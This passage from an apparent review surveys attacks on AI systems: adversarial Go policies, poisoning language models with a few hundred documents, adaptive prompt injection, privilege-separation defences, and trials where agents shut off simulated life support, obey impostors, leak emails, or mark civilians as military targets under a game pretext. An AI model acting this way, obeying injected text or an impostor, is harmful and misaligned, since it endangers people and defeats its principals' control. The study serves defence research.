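The second robot is the better choice only if people teach more than half the time. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) had already proved more generally that, in any game where the human and robot share a payoff, reading people literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about whether they are teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this result.

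*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a robot which treats actions as lessons responds more strongly to people, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control. That is true, but it gives the same control to anyone who can imitate them. If the person wants B and an intruder adds a side block in their name, the robot that treats actions as lessons becomes certain of A and builds the wrong shape. The literal robot raises its probability of A only to 1/3 and completes B. Its weaker response is a disadvantage when the teacher is honest, but it protects against forged actions.

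### Assistants that run on language models

Deployed language models learn mostly by predicting text, copying good answers and, in many cases, training on human ratings. None of these steps requires a model to track the goals its user might have and the probability of each. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. Assistance-game theory assumes a fixed goal from a known set, but people invent and revise goals during a conversation.

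Their system has a language model propose goals in plain English, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always found the right answer when it was among the candidates. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% a model got by answering directly. Being careful about uncertainty doesn't help much if the true goal isn't among the candidates, which is the same as Carey's problem of the wrong prior.

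Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) came closer to a usable assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their program, REVOIR, needs no new training. It uses a language model to generate possible user preferences and predict answers to possible questions, then asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

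Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR when its model of the user was wrong. In a separate question-answering test, a simulated user responded to 20% of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which that model didn't allow for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when it had to commit to one without later corrections. With a small model, it held up even as the share of such replies rose to 90%, while simpler agents got worse. These results are encouraging, but the replies contained no false information. The researchers didn't test a user who confidently gave wrong answers, which would be much harder to handle.

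Simulated users can also cause problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent trained with a very cooperative simulated user. Whenever the agent asked whether there was anything else to add, the simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal. The agent learned to repeat that vague question, which earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks. The researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the verdicts of REVOIR's simulated user with people's and found that it had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected.

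Ordinary reasoning models don't seem to become this cautious by reasoning longer. In the same question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. REVOIR can make such a model ask questions more sensibly, but it uses the same model to propose the goals, score them and simulate the user's replies. A message that misleads the model could therefore corrupt all three steps.

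## Laboratory attacks on trained models

The assistants in the previous section mostly faced people who were clumsy or hard to interpret. In the experiments in this section, researchers deliberately attack trained systems by building hostile opponents, planting bad training data or hiding instructions in text. They measure how often a capable system fails under attack, and find that its ordinary performance is a poor predictor of this failure rate.

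### A weak player that beat a superhuman one

One of the clearest demonstrations comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, and with enough search it was far stronger than any human.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. A program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent chose them the same way it does. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo, trained only on data from its own turns, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo on any position but had no access to its internals. Anyone who can download or buy a program has the same access to it.

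The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary against the repaired program. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. At 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting, KataGo lost 95.7% of games with the repair and 97.3% without it. More search reduced the losses, but at 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

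Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo received no false information. Every stone was visible and every move was legal, so checking where the information came from wouldn't have helped. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. A machine that requests help only when it is unsure would therefore not have requested it. Russell's proposal makes machines unsure of what people want, but that doesn't protect against confident errors about the world.

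### Three repairs that failed

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the newer versions. After further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other defences and a version of this one in which KataGo had practised on many more positions. Retraining the old adversary raised its win rate against that version from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. Another adversary won 91% of its games with a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

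The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then a new adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo.

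The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, in case its design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, and estimated that it played at the level of top humans. It lost 78% of games to a retrained ring adversary even at 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misplays.

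The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move won only 4% at 4,096 steps, after training equivalent to more than 1,400 days on a single graphics processor. But the last adversary from the arms race still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

To human players, all the ring attacks are much the same, and a beginner can learn to avoid them from a short explanation. KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

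Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to fool, and few attackers elsewhere get to play so many practice games against a frozen target. Still, Go should have been a favourable case for the defender. The program was superhuman and had been trained entirely to beat an opponent, and the attacker could only place stones or pass, yet the program was not robust. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, comes from the same AlphaZero family and was not tested against this kind of opponent.

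### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning starts before a model is finished, unlike an adversarial attack on a Go program. Researchers used to assume that poisoning would get harder as models grew, because an attacker would have to control some percentage of a growing body of training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every model size they tested.

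If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the text, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest training set would have taken almost 11,000 on the largest. Clean text apparently doesn't dilute the poisoned text much, probably because ordinary documents never contain the trigger and so don't contradict what the poisoned ones teach. In the truck example from the first section, by contrast, the random errors averaged out because the honest messages kept contradicting them.

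Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later, smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a purpose. This weakens defences that rely on bad data being a small fraction of the total. Some methods for protecting human ratings assume that an attacker has corrupted at most a fraction ε of the comparisons. Gathering ten times as much clean data makes ε ten times smaller, but may leave a planted trigger almost as effective. A limit on the number of bad examples is more meaningful, though a developer has no easy way to know that number.

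The study leaves several questions open. Gibberish is simple to plant and easy to notice, and a lasting preference for the attacker's interests might take far more documents. Leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the later training that makes a model helpful and safe might weaken a backdoor planted earlier. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the developer does.

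A real attacker wouldn't need the model to misbehave often. A model with a backdoor will pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In most early tests of defences against prompt injection, the developer ran a fixed collection of attacks against the protected model and reported what share succeeded. These tests did not simulate an adaptive attacker, who sees the defence before choosing an attack.

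*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to tailor attacks to each defence, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

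Testing against a fixed collection of attacks overstates safety, partly because the attacks are old. They worked on earlier systems, and developers have often seen them or similar ones while building the defence. KataGo was tested this way when it beat the old ring adversary and when it played the arms-race adversaries it had already trained against.

The average success rate also understates the risk. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 attacks, of which 990 never work and 10 always do. The reported success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten will succeed every time.

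A recent test of a commercial agent had the same problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired an outside firm to test how well the agent resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small number of trials.

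Rehberger's attack differed in kind from the 72 scenarios in the firm's sample. It never told the model to do anything harmful, so a safety check that looked for malicious instructions would have had little to find. The problem with the sample wasn't simply its size, because if the scenarios had been drawn at random from all possible attacks, zero successes would make a true success rate above about 4% unlikely.

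The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for one of its models, acknowledges this limit of its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Keeping data away from decisions

Database programmers once had a similar problem. A website visitor could type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. The lasting solution was to send commands and data separately, so that the database treated whatever the visitor typed as a name. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the email it is reading in one stream of tokens, and has to work out which parts are instructions.

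Several groups have therefore redesigned the system surrounding the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces this approach to operating systems, where a trusted process keeps the sensitive privileges, and processes that handle untrusted input must request any important operation from it. In an AI agent, a privileged model sees the user's request and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't act.

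Take a user who asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. The system would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a plan, which is to find the bill, get the amount and account number, and pay.
2. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns those two values.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan with the values filled in.

If the bill contains a hidden order to forward the user's emails, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the plan. Because this protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, it resists adaptive attackers better than programs that try to detect injections or models trained to ignore them. Those defenses often do well only on fixed tests.

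CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. Before acting, the software checks these values against a policy, which might allow payments only to accounts the user has already approved. Without a rule like that, a forged bill with the wrong account number would still get paid. Of the four routes of deception, the design mainly protects against lies about who is speaking. It stops a stranger's text from choosing the action but can't ensure that the text is true, so a planning system built this way would still send trucks down a road that a false report described as safe.

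The design also makes agents less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) notes that such systems take considerable engineering work and don't suit every task. For example, an agent asked to "do whatever the client asks for in this email" can't plan its actions before reading the email.

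A looser version of the design may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read untrusted material, tested a simplified control in the style of CaMeL. The control allowed only commands selected from the user's request, before the agent had read anything else. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did without it. A second control, Progent, didn't clearly reduce successful attacks either, and it cut the number of useful results by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured.

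These findings apply to simplified controls for agents that run commands on a computer, so they don't show that the full CaMeL fails. One possible explanation is that harmless coding jobs and attacks need many of the same commands. A rule about which commands an agent may run would then lack most of the benefit CaMeL gets from tracking the data.

The only added defence that clearly helped in *INFUSE* was a set of models trained to resist injection. In October 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* judged this approach unrealistic for the time being because no major provider offered a robust model. Training has since greatly reduced the reported attack success rates.

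### Low rates and repeated attempts

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted in Willison, 2025). Developers now publish how often these attacks succeed, and some reported rates are low.

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, webpages or files. An outsider would use an indirect attack against a loyal user's agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports October figures for GPT-6 Sol that imply rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

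Anthropic's models have improved too. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts.

| Model | Setting | Success rate |
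|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |

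The companies use different tests, so the table doesn't rank their models. Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

A model that resists injection is not necessarily careful in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. But when the malicious request came from the user, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. Both results are without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

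What a rate of 2.87% means depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2.87%, an attacker has an even chance after 24 attempts and a 95% chance after 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. By this formula, a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt would make success practically certain within 200, but attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 still failed in about a fifth of cases. Some situations were probably easy to attack and others close to impossible. At the extreme, an average of 2.87% could mean that the attack always works in 2.87% of situations and never in the rest, so retrying it would gain nothing. The true chance of success within 100 tries could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 95%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better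 still. Developers who publish the rate after 200 attempts, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, give buyers much more useful information.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. At a 2.87% success rate, an attacker who sends similar messages to 10,000 agents can expect about 287 to obey, whether or not the attempts are independent. This assumes that the laboratory rate carries over to real use. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's figures are the share of attacks that succeeded in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. The rate in practice could be lower, because companies add other safeguards, or higher, because the test attacks came from OpenAI's own tools, including GPT-Red, a model that learned through self-play and produced the direct attacks. In the arms race, KataGo similarly lost very few games to the adversaries it had trained against,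 but 81% to a new one.

A company that sees 99 failed attacks on its email assistant has time to react. But an attacker who can use the same model elsewhere can test attacks privately, as with KataGo, and send the victim only the one that worked. That attack's chance of success may be closer to Rehberger's 60–80% than to 2.87%.

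## Trials of AI agents given false orders, identities and purposes

Most of the attacks described so far lasted for a single task or game. An agent that runs for days gives an attacker more time to persuade it to abandon its instructions, but it also has more time to notice the damage and undo it. Three studies from 2026 tested agents and models with different kinds of lies. In a simulated moon base, the lie was about whose job it was to keep people alive. In a university laboratory, it was often about who was giving the orders, and in a test of military targeting, it was about what the work was for.

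### A life-support operator and a false assignment

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. The habitat runs on a modified version of BioSim, a life-support simulator that began as research at NASA. The agent's instructions give it a standing duty to keep the crew alive and able to work. It can read the state of the air, inspect equipment and change settings. The crew can't leave or rescue themselves.

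Each episode goes like this:

1. The habitat runs by itself for a simulated day, so that the agent takes over a working plant.
2. The agent then works up to 24 shifts, which start four simulated hours apart. On every shift it has to read a radio message with data from the habitat.
3. For the first six shifts, the messages contain only true readings.
4. From the seventh shift on, each message also includes the next part of a fixed script, which argues that keeping the crew alive is not this agent's task.
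5. In the main scripts, only the tenth and eleventh parts name the equipment to switch off.

The attacker can't falsify the readings or touch the equipment. If the agent switches off the oxygen supply or the machines that remove carbon dioxide, it sees the air getting worse and can turn them back on at any time. To kill the crew, the agent has to leave the equipment off shift after shift.

Habdank ran 893 episodes with eleven versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, and kept 720 after an automated check for technical faults. In 35 of the 720, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. Another 12 ended with one to three people dead after a shutdown. The simulator occasionally kills a crew member at random, but in 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent switched off life support and at least one crew member always survived.

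Most of the agents that cut life support worked out that step for themselves. In 70 of the 90 episodes where the main scripts led to a shutdown, the first shutdown came before the script had named any equipment. The early messages described the agent's supposed task so that shutting equipment down seemed right. Five of the 35 whole-crew deaths came from a variant of the script that contained no request to change life support. A filter for dangerous commands would have found nothing in these messages, as with Rehberger's attack on Claude Code. Habdank therefore recommends checking each action against the agent's standing duties when the agent takes it, as well as screening what the agent reads.

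### The same text from a trusted source and from a peer

Habdank also varied how the agent's instructions described the source of the added text. The trusted description called the text the agent's own assignment. Others called it a message from a peer, or unverified text that was explicitly not an order. The table shows how often agents switched off life support at least once, pooled over several scripts and two versions of the instructions.

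| Model | Trusted assignment | Peer message | Unverified text | Whole crew died, trusted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 0 of 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 17 | 7 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | not run | not run | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 never switched off life support in 13 episodes. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched it off in 5 of 10, though a setup error makes its results hard to compare with the others.

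Grok 4.7 provides the cleanest comparison because it received exactly the same script in both conditions. It always obeyed when the script was its assignment and never when the script came from a peer. One agent that refused mentioned the four people on board, but it also pointed out that the message carried no authority, which the trusted version does carry.

Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, and this protects the models as long as the sources are labelled correctly. A capable attacker will therefore try to get into the channel that the agent trusts. Habdank doesn't estimate how hard that would be, so the results for the trusted channel show what happens after another defence has failed. The instructions were also ambiguous, because they told the agent to keep the crew alive and to treat the channel as its assignment without stating which took priority if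 they conflicted. Even so, a human operator with the same instructions would presumably ask somebody before turning off the air.

The models also differed in how often they turned life support back on after shutting it down. GPT-5.6 agents did so at least once in 39 of 48 episodes with a shutdown, while Grok agents did so in 1 of 36. GPT-5.6 agents were also more likely to restore it once carbon dioxide had built up. Some then switched it off again. Grok agents seemed to respond to instructions from the channel and not to air quality. One variant of the script eventually included an instruction to keep all life-support settings in force, and all 17 Grok restorations under that variant happened on the shift when this instruction arrived.

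The agent could easily check some of the lies. One was that the crewed phase of the mission had ended, and another was that a different station had taken over the duty to keep people alive. But the agent's own readings showed four people moving between compartments on a work schedule, and no sign of anyone else running the equipment. A third lie, that the situation was a rehearsal, was one the agent could not check. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent noted that "the board reads the same either way" and kept life support on.

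That agent's response partly answers Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims an agent can't verify. Keeping the air on during a rehearsal wastes some electricity, but turning it off in a real habitat kills four people. The agent can see which mistake to avoid without knowing which situation it is in. However, an agent that rejects every change to its duties will also reject real ones, so a designer still needs some way for mission control to tell it that the crew has gone home.

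### A lethal request and a harmless one

Habdank also tested whether models protect human life more firmly than they protect their other instructions. A second kind of script used the same style of persuasion to get the agent to skip a routine check, in which it read each radio message twice and compared the copies. Skipping the check had no physical effect. If the models gave special weight to human life, they should have refused the lethal request more often than the request to skip the check.

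No model did so by a statistically significant margin. GPT-5.6 did the opposite when the source was trusted. Life support was off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, while agents skipped the check in only 5 of 17. Across the other conditions, the two kinds of script worked about equally often, in 25 of 162 episodes and 25 of 161.

The source of a message affected the outcome far more than the harm it would do. That finding is better supported than any conclusion about the agent's values, and the trials do not show that GPT-5.6 values a routine check more than four lives. The agent could compare the harmless script's claim with its own instructions, but it had no such direct test for the lethal script's claims. Habdank had also spent longer refining the lethal scripts, and made about 100 comparisons, enough for a few striking differences to appear by chance. In 12 of the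 23 conditions, both scripts always failed or both always worked, so the test could not show a difference between them.

GPT-6 looks much safer than GPT-5.6, and its only shutdown lasted just until the next shift. But Habdank tested the newer models only with scripts that had already worked on older models. KataGo's repaired versions also withstood the old attacks but lost many games once the attacks were retrained.

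Habdank went through nine versions of the attack scripts, testing mainly on Grok, and kept the ones that most often caused shutdowns. The results therefore reflect a well-prepared attacker rather than a random sample of attacks, and may exaggerate how much worse Grok is than the other models. Many conditions had only six episodes, and a result of zero in six is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Habdank designed and analysed the study alone. A version of Grok 4.7 decided which episodes were technically valid, but Habdank checked for favouritism and found none.

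A harder problem is that some agents recognized the simulation. Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" in its recorded reasoning before the attack started in 54 of 72 episodes. An agent that thinks nobody is on board may treat the deaths as part of an exercise, so it might behave better in a real habitat. But recognition can't explain the difference between trusted and peer messages. Five of the six Grok 4.7 agents in each condition had mentioned a simulation, yet all six cut life support in the trusted condition and none did in the peer condition. There is no recorded reasoning for GPT-5.6, so nobody can tell whether GPT-6 did better partly because it was better at spotting a test.

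### An impostor with the owner's name

Habdank decided in advance which messages counted as trusted, but an agent in ordinary use has to work that out from what it sees. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, memory that lasted between conversations, and the ability to run commands on their own cloud computers. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

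One researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and told the researcher to go through its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number hadn't changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the display name as proof of identity. The researcher got Ash to delete the files holding its memory, settings and records of the people it had dealt with, and then to reassign administrative access.

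Ash had caught the impostor in the first channel by noticing a change, but nothing visible changed in the second. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found this route. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions, which would work in any Discord channel but not on services without a stable ID.

Many attacks worked without impersonation. Agents carried out most requests from strangers that didn't look harmful, and one agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and store a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added new ones. Ash still trusted the document and followed the new rules, removing people from the server and trying to get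 other agents to shut down.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, whether the researcher hid them in encoded text or put them in a picture. It also rejected more than 14 attempts that used fake administrator tags or similar tricks. An agent called Jarvis, which had already shown a stranger its owner's private emails, refused to alter a bank account number in one of those emails.

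In another case the agents reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email warned that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake" Andy. Both agents rejected it. But they checked the story by asking for confirmation on Discord, and a thief who controlled that account would have given the same confirmation. The two agents then reassured each other, but their agreement added no evidence because both were relying on the same account.

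The researcher offered other kinds of proof, such as a photograph. Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." That is a sensible answer to an impostor, but it would also shut out a real owner who had lost control of the account. These agents faced the same dilemma as the night-fighter pilots and had no second channel for verification.

Shapira and colleagues looked for individual failures and did not try to measure how common they were. Their study shows that such failures can happen to agents with real tools in a messy social setting. The results can't be used to rank the models, because researchers tried different things on Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, than on Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents also used an early version of their software that had many faults. Storing the owner's ID number is an easy fix, but getting an agent to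 understand whom it works for and what each person is entitled to ask is much harder.

### A targeting task described as a game

A user can also lie about their purpose while being truthful about their identity. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports two tests in which models marked military targets in drone images and satellite photographs. In a third test, models surveyed a simulated battlefield and reported whether they could see people. Each time a model reported people, a strike followed, and the model then received pictures of the result. Vals AI also ran versions of its tests that were designed to look like a game to the models.

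EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports on tests of 14 models from eight developers, including results for satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. The figures for drone images come from Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026).

| Model | What the model did | Without the game story | With the game story |
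|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target in drone images | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target in drone images | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the school as a target | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the school as a target | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the school as a target | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the school as a target | 0% | 34% |

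The game story made the most difference to models that would otherwise have refused. Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked the school even without the story, so its result changed by only one trial, out of 32 in each condition. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that overall, about half the models complied at once and almost all complied when told it was for a game. Deception therefore explains only part of the problem, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant.

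Vals AI's drone scenes contained soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, medics and journalists, so the 92% rate for marking at least one target does not measure how often models marked civilians. The company does report that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or badly hurt. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated, which gave models some reason to believe they were looking at a game. But the satellite photographs were real, and the story worked on OpenAI's models there too.

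Vals AI didn't ask the models to decide whether to launch a strike, and it didn't measure how accurate they would be in a working weapon. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered general-purpose models too slow to pick targets live and too demanding for a drone's onboard computers. Its more immediate worry was that someone could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a faster system on the labels. Anthropic responded that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models' training that would cover drones.

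Most models in the battlefield survey carried on after seeing casualties. In Habdank's habitat, one Grok 4.7 agent left life support off after reading that a crew member had died, and described the death in its reasoning as an expected result. If a lie explains why the harm doesn't matter, seeing the harm gives the agent no reason to stop, although such feedback should otherwise help it discover the lie.

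### Signed missions for robots

Security engineers normally guard against false orders by authenticating the sender. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model can't do this reliably by itself, because it reads instructions and data together. A line in its instructions naming the owner is just more text, and the model can't verify that a message comes from that person. Habdank concludes that the people who deploy an agent should decide, outside the model, which channels may change a critical duty. Material that the agent merely reads should never be able to change a duty if breaking it would do irreversible harm.

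In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) designed this kind of outside check for robots. In their main example, an operator signs a mission for a hospital robot to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera reads a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as an update and redirects the robot to Station 103.

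The new route is safe, so a system that checks only for collisions or excessive speed would approve it. But the operator never authorized a delivery to Station 103. The notice might be genuine, out of date or planted by an attacker, and the robot can't determine which.

AuthGuard-R lets the language model propose actions but gives it no power to approve them. Ordinary software runs two separate checks, one for authorization and one for physical safety, and the robot moves only if both succeed. The authorization check confirms that:

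1. the operator's digital signature is valid, which means that nobody has altered the mission since the operator signed it;
2. the mission is still active, so that an attacker can't reuse an old one;
3. the mission names this particular robot;
4. the action, the object, the location and limits such as speed all fall within the mission;
5. enough people have approved the action, if it is a risky one.

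The software also tracks the source of each piece of information. The planner can use text from the camera as evidence that a corridor is closed, but that text can't change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission. The robot software follows the same principle as CaMeL and other designs that separate data from commands.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can get an unauthorized action past the first check only by breaking the cryptography. The attacker would have to forge a signature or find two missions with the same *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that the operator signs in place of the full text. In simplified form:

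chance of a bypass ≤ chance of a forged signature + chance of finding two missions with the same hash

Both chances are negligible with modern methods. The result holds even if the attacker completely controls the language model, so it doesn't depend on how well the model was trained. This is an advantage over the defences in Habdank's study, where safety depended on which model was running the habitat.

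The proof rests on demanding assumptions, though. The attacker must not have the operator's signing key, and must not have tampered with the checking software, its clock, its record of active missions or the robot's positioning system. The software must also translate the planner's proposals into actions correctly. If a robot's navigation system places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the check will approve an action authorised for Room 101, and the robot will carry it out in Room 103. An attacker who can falsify the robot's position can cause this error without forging a signature.

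The researchers tested the authorization check with two language models as planners, using false instructions disguised as camera text, speech and printed notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of 120 trials, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The check rejected all 109 actions. In a separate test with eleven attacks that the researchers wrote by hand, a safety check alone let every attack through. The two checks together stopped all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

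The score of 109 out of 109 mainly shows that the software works as designed, because "unauthorized" here means outside the signed mission, which is exactly what the software checks. An early mistake is more informative. The researchers had meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left this condition out of the signed mission, so the check allowed the planner's proposal to go back. After they added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

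It has long been hard to write a reward function that captures everything one wants, and the same is true of a mission. The problem is smaller for a mission because it covers one task and a person can read it before signing. But the narrower the mission, the more often the robot will have to stop and ask for a new one. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often that would happen, and the researchers haven't yet tested the system in a full simulator or on a physical robot.

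An attacker who can't redirect the robot may still be able to stop it. If the planner accepts a false notice that Station 101 is closed, it may keep proposing trips that the check rejects, and the medicine won't arrive. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for human help. These make a stuck robot safer but don't get the medicine delivered.

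### Genuine orders from people who have been deceived

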